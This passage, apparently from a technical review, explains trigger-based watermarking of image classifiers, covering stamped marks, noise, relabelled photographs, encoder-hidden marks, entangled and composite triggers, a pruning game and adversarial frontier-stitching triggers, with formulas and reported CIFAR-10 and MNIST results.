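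Their measurements also suggest that triggers may not have to be separate to preserve clean accuracy. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their foreign images had a similarity of 0.19, and clean accuracy was 93.70%. Adding a loss term that rewards similarity raised the similarity to 0.92 with an accuracy of 93.31%, compared with 93.55% for an unmarked network. An older method of increasing the overlap reached 0.85 but reduced accuracy to 90.13%. The loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on how the owner creates the overlap.

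## How do added patterns and noise work as triggers?

A pattern or noise trigger is a photograph from the classifier's task with a mark added and its label changed. The mark may be a logo, a faint signature or random noise. The owner can often make new triggers later by adding the same mark to new photographs.

### Stamping a mark and adding noise

Suppose that x is a photograph whose colour values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The owner chooses a mark p and a mask M, which equals 1 at the pixels the mark covers and 0 everywhere else. The marked photograph is

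$$x' = (1-\alpha M)\odot x + \alpha M\odot p$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel and α, between 0 and 1, is the opacity of the mark. The owner then trains the network to give x′ the target label z. At an opacity of 1, the mark replaces whatever was underneath. At 0.5, a white mark turns a colour value of 0.4 into 0.7. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) uses this formula with white marks for another purpose, which is to spoil a dataset for anyone who trains on it without permission. It relies on the tendency of networks to learn a prominent mark as a shortcut and neglect the objects in the pictures. An owner relies on the same tendency, but marks only a small share of the images.

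Noise and faint signatures are usually added to the photograph:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \alpha m)$$

Here m contains one number for each colour value, α sets the strength, and clipping sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. For Gaussian noise, the numbers in m are drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An adversarial perturbation uses the same formula, but the owner calculates m from the network's gradient.

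A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each of its 1,024 pixels has three colour values, for a total of 3,072. The word "TEST" fits in the corner if each letter is three pixels wide and five high.

| Mark | Pixels covered | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 square | 25 | 2.4% |
| "TEST" in 3 × 5 letters | 36 | 3.5% |
| 8 × 8 square | 64 | 6.3% |
| 16 × 16 square | 256 | 25% |
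| Full-image noise | 1,024 | 100% |

The noise can also be very strong. When Lukas and colleagues reproduced Zhang and colleagues' noise triggers, they tried standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.0. At 0.4, the noise pushes a mid-grey value of 0.5 to one of the two limits of the pixel range about 21% of the time. At 1.0, this happens about 62% of the time, and a person would struggle to see the car.

### Zhang and colleagues' content and noise schemes

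For the content scheme, Gu and colleagues have the owner train the network on the cars stamped with "TEST" together with all the original data. The original data includes unstamped cars with their correct label, so only the mark separates the two groups, and the network has to use it to learn both labels. The noise scheme follows the same steps with Gaussian noise in place of the word.

Zhang and colleagues tested their schemes on two image benchmarks and reported that they identified every watermarked model correctly. According to figures Li and colleagues list, clean accuracy on MNIST was slightly higher than without a watermark, at 99.46% with content triggers and 99.41% with noise triggers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.19 percentage points with content triggers and 0.11 with noise triggers. In one example, the CIFAR-10 network classified a photograph as an automobile and the marked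 version as an airplane, both with more than 99.9% confidence.

Watermarking with Zhang and colleagues' three kinds of trigger also had little effect on clean accuracy in stronger networks. In *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues (2018) embedded 20 triggers of each kind in larger networks and averaged the clean accuracies. The average was 91.65% for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 91.42% before watermarking, and 74.09% for an ImageNet network, compared with 74.73%. They found no threshold for a successful identification in Zhang and colleagues' paper, so they chose 80% trigger accuracy.

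Descriptions of the noise scheme differ on what the owner adds. Gu and colleagues call it "pre-specified" Gaussian noise but don't say whether every photograph receives the same noise. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, state that the owner draws one instance of Gaussian noise and adds it to every trigger. Chen and colleagues describe the triggers as "random images", which would mean there is no photograph underneath. A single fixed instance seems the best reading, because it fits both the word "pre-specified" and the secret mask that Lukas and colleagues describe. Gu and colleagues see an advantage over a logo in that a thief who recovers the noise will find it hard to tell from meaningless noise.

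### Guo and Potkonjak's hidden signature

*Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2018) uses a mark that people are not supposed to see. According to Boenisch, it encodes the owner's n-bit signature. Li and colleagues say the owner adds a pseudorandom sequence of bits at random pixel positions, using the additive formula with a small α. If each bit of a 128-bit signature took up one pixel, the signature would occupy an eighth of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

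The owner first trains the network on unsigned images, then fine-tunes it until it gives the signed ones their new labels. The owner chooses α by binary search between a minimum and a maximum, looking for a signature too faint to see but strong enough for the network to detect. Shafieinejad and colleagues group the scheme with visible logos that all lead to one label, whereas Li and colleagues give a more detailed account in which the labels can be random.

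A faint signature reduces false alarms because an unmarked network should still classify a marked car as an automobile, whereas its labels for abstract art are largely arbitrary. If such a network misclassifies 7% of photographs and its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong labels, it will match the trigger label by chance on about 0.8% of triggers, compared with the 10% expected for random labels on unfamiliar images. The rate will be higher for classes that networks often confuse, such as the cats that Lukas and colleagues marked and relabelled as dogs.

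Strong noise may remove this advantage by hiding the photograph. An unmarked network might then put most of the triggers in one class, as Choi and colleagues' network did with random inputs.

Boenisch warns that the scheme is vulnerable to ambiguity attacks. The signature ties the owner's triggers to the owner but does not by itself stop someone else from presenting counterfeit triggers.

### How a network extends the mark to new images

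A network can learn a shared mark as a single rule, so the owner can test a suspect model with images that were not used in training. Shafieinejad and colleagues point out that any image with the same logo or fixed noise will do. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with a single street photograph, the pattern also worked on nearly all CIFAR-10 test images, which shows that the background can matter very little.

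The labels also have to follow a rule. If each signed photograph had a random label, the network would have to memorise the pictures. A rule such as labelling signed cars as frogs and signed ships as deer could extend to new images.

The rule also may not extend to other classes. If the owner marked only cars, the network may have learned to label any image containing "TEST" as "airplane", or to do so only for cars. The training data doesn't determine how it should label a marked horse. Marking photographs from several classes removes the ambiguity.

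A mark that works on any image, such as a logo, gives the owner an almost unlimited supply of queries. In CIFAR-10, for example, the owner can add it to any of the 9,000 test photographs, out of 10,000, that lie outside the target class. A large supply matters most when theft has weakened the watermark. Xu and colleagues calculated that the owner may then need thousands of different queries, which a set of a hundred memorised images cannot provide.

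The owner can also send every photograph twice, with and without the mark. Gu and colleagues' patent covers a test of this kind, which requires the suspect model to return the true label for the plain image and the target label for the marked one. This rules out a model that calls most cars airplanes, but not a model without the watermark that happens to react to the logo. As with handwritten 1s, thousands of matches are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

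### When similar marks also work

A network that has learned to recognise a mark will probably also respond to some variations of it. Gu and colleagues want only images with the exact content to produce the target label, but ordinary training does little to enforce this. If all the marked images say "TEST" and none of the others contain any writing, the rule "some white letters in the corner" fits the training data equally well. Noise has the same problem if the network learns to label grainy images in general as "airplane".

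This looseness could help a thief, who may guess a similar mark or reconstruct an approximate one from the network. *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks* (2021) reconstructed approximate versions of a "TEST" logo and a white square this way.

It could also affect customers, who might get the target label by accident when they upload a captioned photograph or a grainy one taken at night. Clean accuracy would not reveal this, because the test photographs have no captions and little grain.

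One remedy is to also train on near misses, which are images that carry a similar mark but keep their true labels. WaNet, a backdoor method that slightly warps images instead of stamping them, does something similar. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad et al., 2023), it warps and relabels 10% of the training images, then applies the warp together with random noise to another 20%, which keep their true labels. An owner could likewise include cars stamped with other words and label them "automobile". The network would then have to distinguish the trigger word from other words, which might make the watermark harder to learn.

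### How size, position and visibility affect learning

Abad and colleagues studied backdoors as attacks, but their trigger, a square stamped on the image, is the same kind an owner could use for a watermark. They trained 11,120 backdoored networks across four architectures, varying the square's size, position and colour and the share of training images that carried it. The squares were 4%, 6% or 8% as wide and high as the image, so even the largest covered only 0.64% of its area, less than the 5 × 5 square in the table above.

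Small differences in size had large effects. With black squares in the bottom-right corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet gave the target label to about 40% of marked images when the square was 6% wide and to more than 90% when it was 8% wide. In another comparison, a GoogLeNet went from around 10%, the rate expected with ten classes if the mark had no effect, to more than 80%. Size mattered more than the share of marked images, although marking more images generally helped too.

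The best position for the square depended on the dataset. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle, where they compete with the main object. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, squares mostly failed in the corners but worked in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in those pictures are less often centred.

Colour matters because the mark has to differ from what normally appears in that part of the image. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so black squares in the corners had little effect, while white ones worked. On CIFAR-10, a GoogLeNet trained with the smallest squares on 0.5% of the images responded to about 10% of black marks and almost 90% of white ones, though the two marks were in different corners.

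These networks had already been trained on other images, and for the most part only their last layer and a few scaling parameters could change. That probably makes tiny marks harder to learn than when an owner trains the whole network. AlexNet, the oldest of the four architectures, hardly learned the mark until the researchers let more of its layers change. The exact sizes at which marks began to work may therefore not apply to watermarking, but contrast and size probably still matter.

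Watermarking experiments sometimes use even fewer marked images. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) uses trigger sets of 200 images alongside CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. That is 0.4%, just below the lowest share Abad and colleagues tried. An owner with so few triggers can compensate by repeating them. Lukas and colleagues repeated each CIFAR-10 trigger 100 times.

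There is less evidence about opacity. Abad and colleagues left out marks blended over the whole image because an earlier study had found solid squares more effective. Lowering α shrinks the difference between marked and unmarked images, so at some point the network can no longer separate them without harming its main task. Guo and Potkonjak's binary search can find that point for a particular network.

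### The mark as a secret in a game

Only the owner knows the mark. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, analyse how much this advantage helps when a thief tries to prune the watermark away. In their game, the owner first embeds the mark. The thief then examines the network, estimates which neurons respond to the mark, and decides what share k of the neurons to delete.

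The analysis assumes that the watermark occupies a fraction ρ of the neurons, that a more complex mark makes those neurons harder to find, and that clean accuracy falls in proportion to k as long as k is small. It also assumes that pruning weakens the watermark exponentially. If W₀ is the trigger accuracy before pruning, the trigger accuracy afterwards satisfies

$$W(k) \le W_0\,e^{-ak} + r, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{\rho}$$

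where γ is the share of marked images in training, η measures how effectively the thief's pruning hits the watermark, and r is a remainder that pruning cannot remove. A complex mark lowers η and raises r.

The thief wants to lower the trigger accuracy without losing much clean accuracy or spending much effort. Treating the bound as if it were exact, and leaving out terms that do not depend on k, the thief maximises

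$$\beta W_0\,(1-e^{-ak}) - (s+c)\,k$$

where β is the value the thief places on weakening the watermark, s is the clean accuracy lost per unit of pruning and c is the cost of the work. Each further deletion weakens the watermark less than the one before but costs the same, so the thief should stop when the gain no longer covers the cost:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta W_0\,a}{s+c}\right)$$

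If βW₀a is no larger than s + c, even the first deletion is not worthwhile and the thief should leave the network alone.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a 5 × 5 square in the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images. Clean accuracy was 79.47% and trigger accuracy 90.39%. Deleting 5% of the neurons lowered these to 78.85% and 85.04%. The best amount of pruning was 2.07% according to the formula and 2% in the experiment.

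That agreement is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers fitted the formula separately at twelve places in the network, the predicted best amount to delete was half the neurons at six of them. At all six, deleting 3% worked best in the measurements, which went no higher than 5%.

Huang and colleagues' theory also conflicts with their conclusions. Their formula implies that a watermark concentrated in few neurons (a small ρ) is easier to remove, and they advise owners to spread it out, yet they conclude that sparser watermarks are more robust. The formula also implies that using more marked images in training makes the watermark easier to remove, contrary to what one would expect. Finally, their inequality sets an upper bound on trigger accuracy, although they describe it as a lower bound on detection accuracy, so it does not guarantee the owner any minimum accuracy.

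The game also gives the thief an unrealistic goal, because it rewards every small drop in trigger accuracy. At the recommended amount of pruning, trigger accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A real thief gains nothing from such a drop unless it brings trigger accuracy below the owner's threshold, and an owner with a pattern trigger can always mark more photographs and send more queries.

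## How do in-distribution images work as triggers?

An in-distribution trigger is the same kind of image the classifier normally handles, so it shows little or no sign of being a trigger. But the classifier already labels such images correctly, and the owner has to train it to give the trigger a different label without changing its labels for similar images.

### Ordinary photographs with wrong labels

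The simplest scheme changes only the label. In *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, Namba and Sakuma (2019) pick 30 training photographs at random and, without altering the images, give each a random wrong label, such as "cat" for one photograph of a dog. They wanted to defeat a thief who passes queries through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds task images and tends to blur out logos and noise. An unaltered photograph has no added mark to blur out, and the thief never sees the target label.

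The network has to classify one image of a dog as a cat and still recognise all other dogs, so it must memorise each trigger as an exception. Namba and Sakuma found in preliminary experiments that pruning or a little more training erased such exceptions almost at once. They attribute this to overfitting, and argue that pruning and retraining easily change predictions that depend on many small weights.

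Their remedy, exponential weighting, makes the network rely on its large weights. The owner first trains the network normally, then replaces each weight θᵢ in a layer with

$$\theta_i' = \frac{e^{T|\theta_i|}}{\max_j e^{T|\theta_j|}}\;\theta_i$$

and continues training with the triggers included. The largest weight in the layer keeps its value, and the others shrink more the smaller they are. Namba and Sakuma set T to 2 on all four of their datasets. If the largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.18 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.017, so the ratio between the largest and the smallest of these grows from 10 to about 60. Because the network learns the triggers under this transformation, they depend mainly on large weights, which pruning leaves in place.

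The strength of the effect depends on the size of the weights. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.2, a T of 2 shrinks each weight by at most a third. An owner would probably have to choose T separately for each network.

Unaltered photographs have other drawbacks as triggers. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *MEA-Defender* that the network may give the same wrong labels to similar photographs from honest customers. Such triggers are also easy to forge. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 92% mislabels about 800 of the 10,000 test photographs, and anyone could collect 30 of these mistakes and present them as triggers. Only a commitment dated before the model's release would distinguish the labels the owner chose from the model's ordinary errors.

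Hu and colleagues argue that wrong labels on task images conflict with the task itself. Let Ŷ be the classifier's answer, Y the true class, Y_w a target label chosen independently of the true class, and C the number of classes. They prove that

$$I(\hat Y; Y_w \mid Y) \;\le\; \log C - I(\hat Y; Y)$$

The left side measures how much the answer reveals about the watermark once the true class is known. An answer chosen from ten classes can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. If the answer always reveals the true class, and the classes are equally common, identifying the class uses all of those bits and the answer carries no information about the watermark.

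The bound applies only to images whose answers have to serve both purposes. An owner gives up the true answer on only a few triggers, so the bound alone doesn't explain why accuracy on other images suffers. The loss seems to occur because the model generalises from the triggers' wrong labels to other images. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with rotated photographs from one class, giving them all the same wrong label reduced clean accuracy slightly more than mislabelling that entire class would have. Random labels, which gave the model no such rule to generalise, reduced it much less.

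### A mark hidden by an encoder

Li, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, alter the photographs too slightly for people to see. They call this a blind watermark. A small neural network, the encoder, takes a training photograph and the owner's logo and produces a near-copy of the photograph. The owner makes triggers this way from 1% of the training images and gives each a random target label.

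Two other networks take part in the training. A discriminator tries to tell the encoder's pictures from real photographs, and the classifier learns to give the triggers their target labels. For a photograph x, its near-copy x′ and target label z, the encoder minimises

$$\alpha\,(x-x')^2+\beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)-\gamma\log D(x')-\delta\log F_z(x')$$

The first term compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. The second uses the structural similarity index, which compares their local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. D is the discriminator's probability that x′ is a real photograph, and F_z is the classifier's probability for the target label. Li, Hu and colleagues set the four coefficients to 3, 5, 0.1 and 0.01 after a search.

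The trigger image must differ slightly from the original, because otherwise the classifier would be trained on the same picture with two different labels. The classifier learns to recognise this difference. The owner trains the encoder and the classifier together, so the difference adapts to that particular classifier.

The difference also varies with each photograph's texture, which makes it hard to reuse on another picture. In a classifier marked with the "TEST" logo, adding the logo to new photographs produced the target label more than 91% of the time. Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that a forger cannot do the same with the differences in their trigger images. They also repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds. Each set of triggers worked on its own classifier and mostly failed on the others, although one mismatched pair reached 68%.

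Marked networks gave the target label for more than 90% of the triggers, and unmarked ones for 9–13%. A likely explanation for the second figure is that the randomly assigned target label is the true one about a tenth of the time. Li, Hu and colleagues call it random guessing, but an accurate classifier doesn't guess on pictures that look like ordinary photographs. Triggers assigned their true label would not help identify the owner.

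Li, Hu and colleagues also say that the logo ties the model to its owner. That link seems indirect, because none of the three networks recovers the logo from a trigger. A judge would have to run the owner's encoder to see that the logo was used at all.

### Tying the watermark to the task

A trigger can look like task data and still be an isolated exception inside the network. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a tiny network to show what happens to such an exception when a thief trains a new model on the original's answers. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should output 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. The following function does both:

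$$\hat y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

Here R replaces negative numbers with 0, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, where anything above a half counts as 1. For ordinary inputs, the expression in brackets simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, as the task requires. When x₂ is −1, the expression equals x₁, which is positive, so the output is 1.

The thief queries this network with ordinary inputs only. Jia and colleagues trained a copy this way, and on those inputs it computes 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which is almost exactly right. But when x₂ is −1, the copy's terms for x₂ drop out and the result is at most −0.04, so it outputs 0. The copy therefore loses the watermark, even though the neurons that carried it in the original network also contributed to the task. For a watermark to survive this kind of copying, the network's outputs on ordinary inputs must also constrain its outputs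 on the triggers, because sharing neurons is not enough.

Xiao and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. If the original model's outputs on the thief's queries are perpendicular to its outputs on the triggers, no model the thief fits to those queries can reproduce the trigger outputs.

Entangled, composite and coupled watermarks all try to solve this problem by making the network recognise triggers by features that it also needs for ordinary images. A thief who copies the task should then copy the watermark too, and should not be able to remove it without damaging the network's performance on the task. The schemes differ in how they try to make the network share these features.

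### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues first tested an ordinary pattern trigger. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST digits, using a white square of 3 × 3 pixels as the trigger. Digits with the square activated fewer and different neurons than digits without it. Entangled watermarking keeps this kind of trigger but adds a loss that makes the network represent images with and without the trigger similarly.

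The owner first chooses a source class, which supplies the pictures, and a target class, which supplies the label. Jia and colleagues want the two classes to differ clearly in meaning, so that an unmarked network would hardly ever confuse them. This makes false alarms rarer, but entanglement is easier when the classes share features, which may be why some descriptions of the scheme have the owner look for two similar classes.

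The position of the mark also matters. A horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7. If 7 is the target class, unmarked networks may also give the target label, and the marked network may become worse at telling real 1s from real 7s. To choose a position, the owner calculates how strongly each pixel affects the entanglement loss described below, slides the shape of the mark across the resulting map, and places the mark where the response is greatest.

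The owner can then adjust the marked pictures in small gradient steps. Some steps make a separate, unmarked network less likely to assign the target label, and others make entanglement easier. The method comes from adversarial examples, but the first kind of step has the opposite aim because it moves the picture away from the target class.

The entanglement loss itself is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points are mixed. In a given layer, each image becomes a point xᵢ, whose coordinates are the activations of that layer. Its group yᵢ is either "trigger" or "ordinary image of the target class". For N points, the loss is

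$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the share of a point's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group, with close neighbours counting more than distant ones. The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. If T is 1 and a trigger has two neighbours, another trigger at a squared distance of 1 and an ordinary image at a squared distance of 4, the fraction is about 0.95 and the trigger contributes 0.05 to the average. If the ordinary image is also at a squared distance of 1, the fraction drops to a half and the contribution rises to 0.69. A high average therefore means the groups are mixed.

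The owner wants them mixed, so the training objective subtracts this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}^{(l)}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, the sum runs over the layers, and κ sets the weight given to entanglement. Each layer has its own temperature, which is adjusted during training. The owner alternates several ordinary batches, for which κ is zero, with one batch of triggers and target-class images. Jia and colleagues recommend about half as many triggers as ordinary images, which increases the training data to 1.5 to 2 times its original amount.

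In plots of a network trained on MNIST, the triggers formed a separate cluster after ordinary training but overlapped with the digits of the target class after entangled training. A separate measure of similarity between the two groups' internal representations also rose with κ. Early layers learned features useful for both groups, and only the later layers had to separate them. Applying the loss only to the last layers seemed to be enough, and it slightly improved accuracy.

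Entanglement was harder in ResNets, whose residual connections add a block's input to its output. Jia and colleagues suspect that marked and ordinary images share few features in these networks, and that entangling them therefore makes the network confuse the source and target classes. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet's trigger accuracy was only 26 percentage points above that of an unmarked network, compared with nearly 100 points for their MNIST network. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, and copies trained on the marked networks' outputs kept part of the watermark.

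### Combining photographs from several classes

Most of the remaining designs build the trigger from pieces of task images instead of adding a foreign mark. For their CIFAR-10 watermark, Lv and colleagues combine a photograph of an airplane with one of an automobile and label the result "bird". Both photographs come from the task, but an honest customer is unlikely to submit such a combination.

Lv and colleagues make each trigger by combining two photographs. By default, they crop one and paste it onto the other at a set size, position and angle. The owner can also average the pixels, assemble the picture from strips of both photographs, or use an autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder turns each photograph into a list of numbers, the owner mixes the two lists in a fixed proportion, and the decoder turns the mixture back into a picture. All four methods worked well. The network also learns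 a general rule for recognizing the combination, and Lv and colleagues tested each model with at least 1,000 different triggers.

The training objective has three parts. The first is the ordinary task loss. The second, the watermark loss, contains both a verification loss, which rewards the answer "bird", and a combination loss:

$$L_{com} = KL\big(F(x_w)\,\|\,F(x_a)\big) + KL\big(F(x_w)\,\|\,F(x_b)\big)$$

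F(x_w) is the network's output for the trigger, and F(x_a) and F(x_b) are its outputs for the airplane and the automobile. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This loss keeps the trigger's output close to outputs that the task already produces, so that a thief who copies the task will also learn that region of the output space.

The third part, the evasion loss, covers images that combine airplanes and automobiles in other ways. The owner labels each one "airplane" or "automobile", so that only the secret method of combination produces "bird". These images are near misses, like the wrongly worded logos an owner could add to a pattern scheme. They also stop a thief from discovering the two source classes by trying random mixtures.

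The combination loss and the verification loss pull in different directions. The combination loss is lowest when the output is divided between airplane and automobile, and the verification loss when all the probability goes to bird. An output of 40% bird, 30% airplane and 30% automobile would be a compromise that still gives the right label. Lv and colleagues found that fixed coefficients didn't balance the objectives well. They recalculate the coefficients during training, choosing positive values αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

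$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla l_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where ∇lᵢ is the gradient of the i-th loss. Unless the smallest possible value is zero, the resulting combination gives a direction in which a small step lowers all the losses at once.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, had already built triggers from two classes in a simpler way. Their direct method puts one photograph in the top-left corner of a larger canvas and the other in the bottom-right, leaving the other two corners white. Both objects remain complete, but the white corners are conspicuous. Their other method blends the photographs as r·x₁ + (1 − r)·x₂, and it worked about equally well with r at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

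This blending resembles MixUp, a common way of improving accuracy, in which a blend of a car and a cat is labeled partly car and partly cat. Wen and colleagues give the blend a third label instead. An owner who also uses MixUp would therefore train the network on conflicting labels for similar images.

Wen and colleagues don't add an entanglement loss. They rely on the pictures to provide the connection, and on random masking to spread the watermark through the network. At each training step, they set a random selection of weights in the convolutional layers to zero, scale up the rest to compensate, and update only the weights that remain. A layer with weights W, input x and bias b then computes

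$$y = f\!\left(\frac{W\odot M}{1-p}\,x + b\right)$$

where f is the layer's activation function, M contains a 0 for each masked weight and a 1 for each of the others, and p is the share of masked weights. Because any weight may be missing at any step, the network cannot leave the watermark to a few of them. The masking imitates a pruning attack during training, much as exponential weighting prepares a network for the loss of its small weights.

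### DeepTracer and class-feature watermarks

Yang and colleagues think that triggers made from two classes still overlap too little with the task. The two classes may lie close together in the network's feature space, and cropping photographs or cutting them into strips leaves the objects incomplete. In DeepTracer, the owner takes four whole photographs from four classes, shrinks each to a quarter of its size and fits them together into one picture. A CIFAR-10 trigger therefore consists of four images of 16 × 16 pixels. Using more than four classes did not help, because the images became too small to preserve their features.

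To choose the source classes, the owner averages the features that an unmarked network computes for each class, groups these averages into four clusters, and takes the class nearest each cluster's centre. This spreads the source classes across the feature space.

DeepTracer also adds a coupling loss. Let fᵢ be the network's output vector for image i, c_j the average output for class j, yᵢ the image's label and m a chosen margin. For N images, the loss is

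$$L_{cpl} = \frac{\lambda_3}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_4}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne y_i}\max\big(0,\; m-\lVert f_i-c_j\rVert\big)^2$$

The first part draws each image towards the centre of its labelled class, and the second keeps it at least a distance m from the other centres. A trigger's labelled class is the target class, so DeepTracer moves triggers towards the target class, as Jia and colleagues do. This avoids the conflict between the combination and verification losses. Lv and colleagues instead keep triggers near the source classes.

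The first part can teach some of the watermark by itself. Without the usual trigger loss, it gave the marked network a trigger accuracy of 56.86%, though almost none of this carried over to a stolen copy. With all the losses together, the marked network's trigger accuracy reached 100%. Yang and colleagues found in their activation maps that these triggers activated nearly the same regions as ordinary images, unlike the abstract art they had tested.

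The owner then simulates a theft by training a surrogate network on the marked network's outputs for unrelated photographs. The owner keeps only the triggers that work on both the marked network and the surrogate but not on an unmarked network. From these, Yang and colleagues select the 2,000 that the surrogate assigns to the target class with the highest confidence. This selection assumes that a real thief's copy will behave somewhat like the surrogate.

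Xiao and colleagues see a weakness in any trigger made by altering a task image and changing its label. The network must label the original and altered images differently, so a decision boundary must lie between them. An attacker who doesn't know the watermark can still disturb that region by making large changes to ordinary images, giving them random labels and training the network on them.

Their class-feature watermark doesn't pair triggers with ordinary originals on the other side of a decision boundary. Its triggers are images from outside the task that all share one label, and only training connects them to the task. The owner trains the model to represent the triggers more like task images and also closer to one another. Without this second step, model extraction could scatter the artificial class, because it distorts the representations of such varied images unevenly.

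### In-distribution in pixels or in features

Xiao and colleagues use trigger images from outside the task that share features with it. Namba and Sakuma use ordinary images from the task, but the network may still store each one as an isolated exception. "In-distribution" can therefore describe either the image itself or how the network represents it.

Jia and colleagues' triggers are in-distribution mainly in the second sense. Their standard version has a visible mark, such as a white square, but another version takes its pictures from a different dataset. They used that version for ResNets, with photographs of house numbers as triggers for CIFAR-10. The difference between the versions helps explain why Hu and colleagues call the scheme in-distribution, while Yang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues call it out-of-distribution.

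Composite triggers also look unlike clean data, even when they are built only from task images. No CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, looks like a picture made of four smaller photographs. Hu and colleagues' proof about images that never occur in clean data should therefore apply to these triggers too. However, the proof does not show that a thief can find the representation that discards the watermark, and entangled training is meant to lead the network to a different representation.

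## How do adversarial perturbations work as triggers?

To make an adversarial-perturbation trigger, the owner uses the classifier's gradient to alter a photograph from the classifier's task. The alteration moves the photograph towards the point where the predicted label changes, or just past it. Separately trained classifiers often label such images differently, so a model's labels for them can help identify it.

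### Decision boundaries and the fast gradient sign method

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into ten regions, one for each label, separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. Most small changes to a clear photograph leave it in the same region, but a small change in the right direction can move it across a boundary.

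Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap way to find such a direction, the fast gradient sign method. For a photograph x with true label y, the perturbed photograph is

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient contains one number for each colour value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The method keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every colour value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed.

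For example, a classifier might take an image with three values, compute the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and label the image "automobile" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) has a score of 0.2, so its label is "automobile". The loss for "automobile" rises as the score falls, so the method lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂. With ε at 0.05, the image becomes (0.45, 0.35, 0.05), which has a score of −0.1 and the label "truck".

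The three shifts lowered the score by 0.3 because they all worked in the same direction. The more values an image has, the smaller each shift can be for the same effect. If an image has 3,072 values and the average weight is 0.02, a hundredth of the average above, an ε of about 0.005 is enough, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score about 55 times less. This is the main difference between a noise trigger and an adversarial one.

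Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. For one ImageNet photograph, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record altered the classification by GoogLeNet, a large network.

For a linear classifier, the gradient-sign method finds the most damaging change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper's tests showed that an image and its perturbed version lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The method still fools networks, but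 an owner has to run the perturbed image through the network to find out how the perturbation changes the output.

### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer and colleagues place their triggers near a decision boundary partly because clear, correctly labelled images can't be used to identify a model. They also rejected arbitrary images with changed labels, which would identify a model but may lie far from any boundary, because they expected that forcing the network to relabel such images would damage it considerably.

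The algorithm has four steps:

1. Perturb a large set of labelled images with the fast gradient sign method.
2. Pick perturbed images at random, using only those whose originals the network classified correctly. Keep equal numbers of images that now fool the network ("true adversaries") and images that it still gets right ("false adversaries").
3. Give every image the true label of the photograph it came from.
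4. Fine-tune the network on these images until it classifies all of them correctly.

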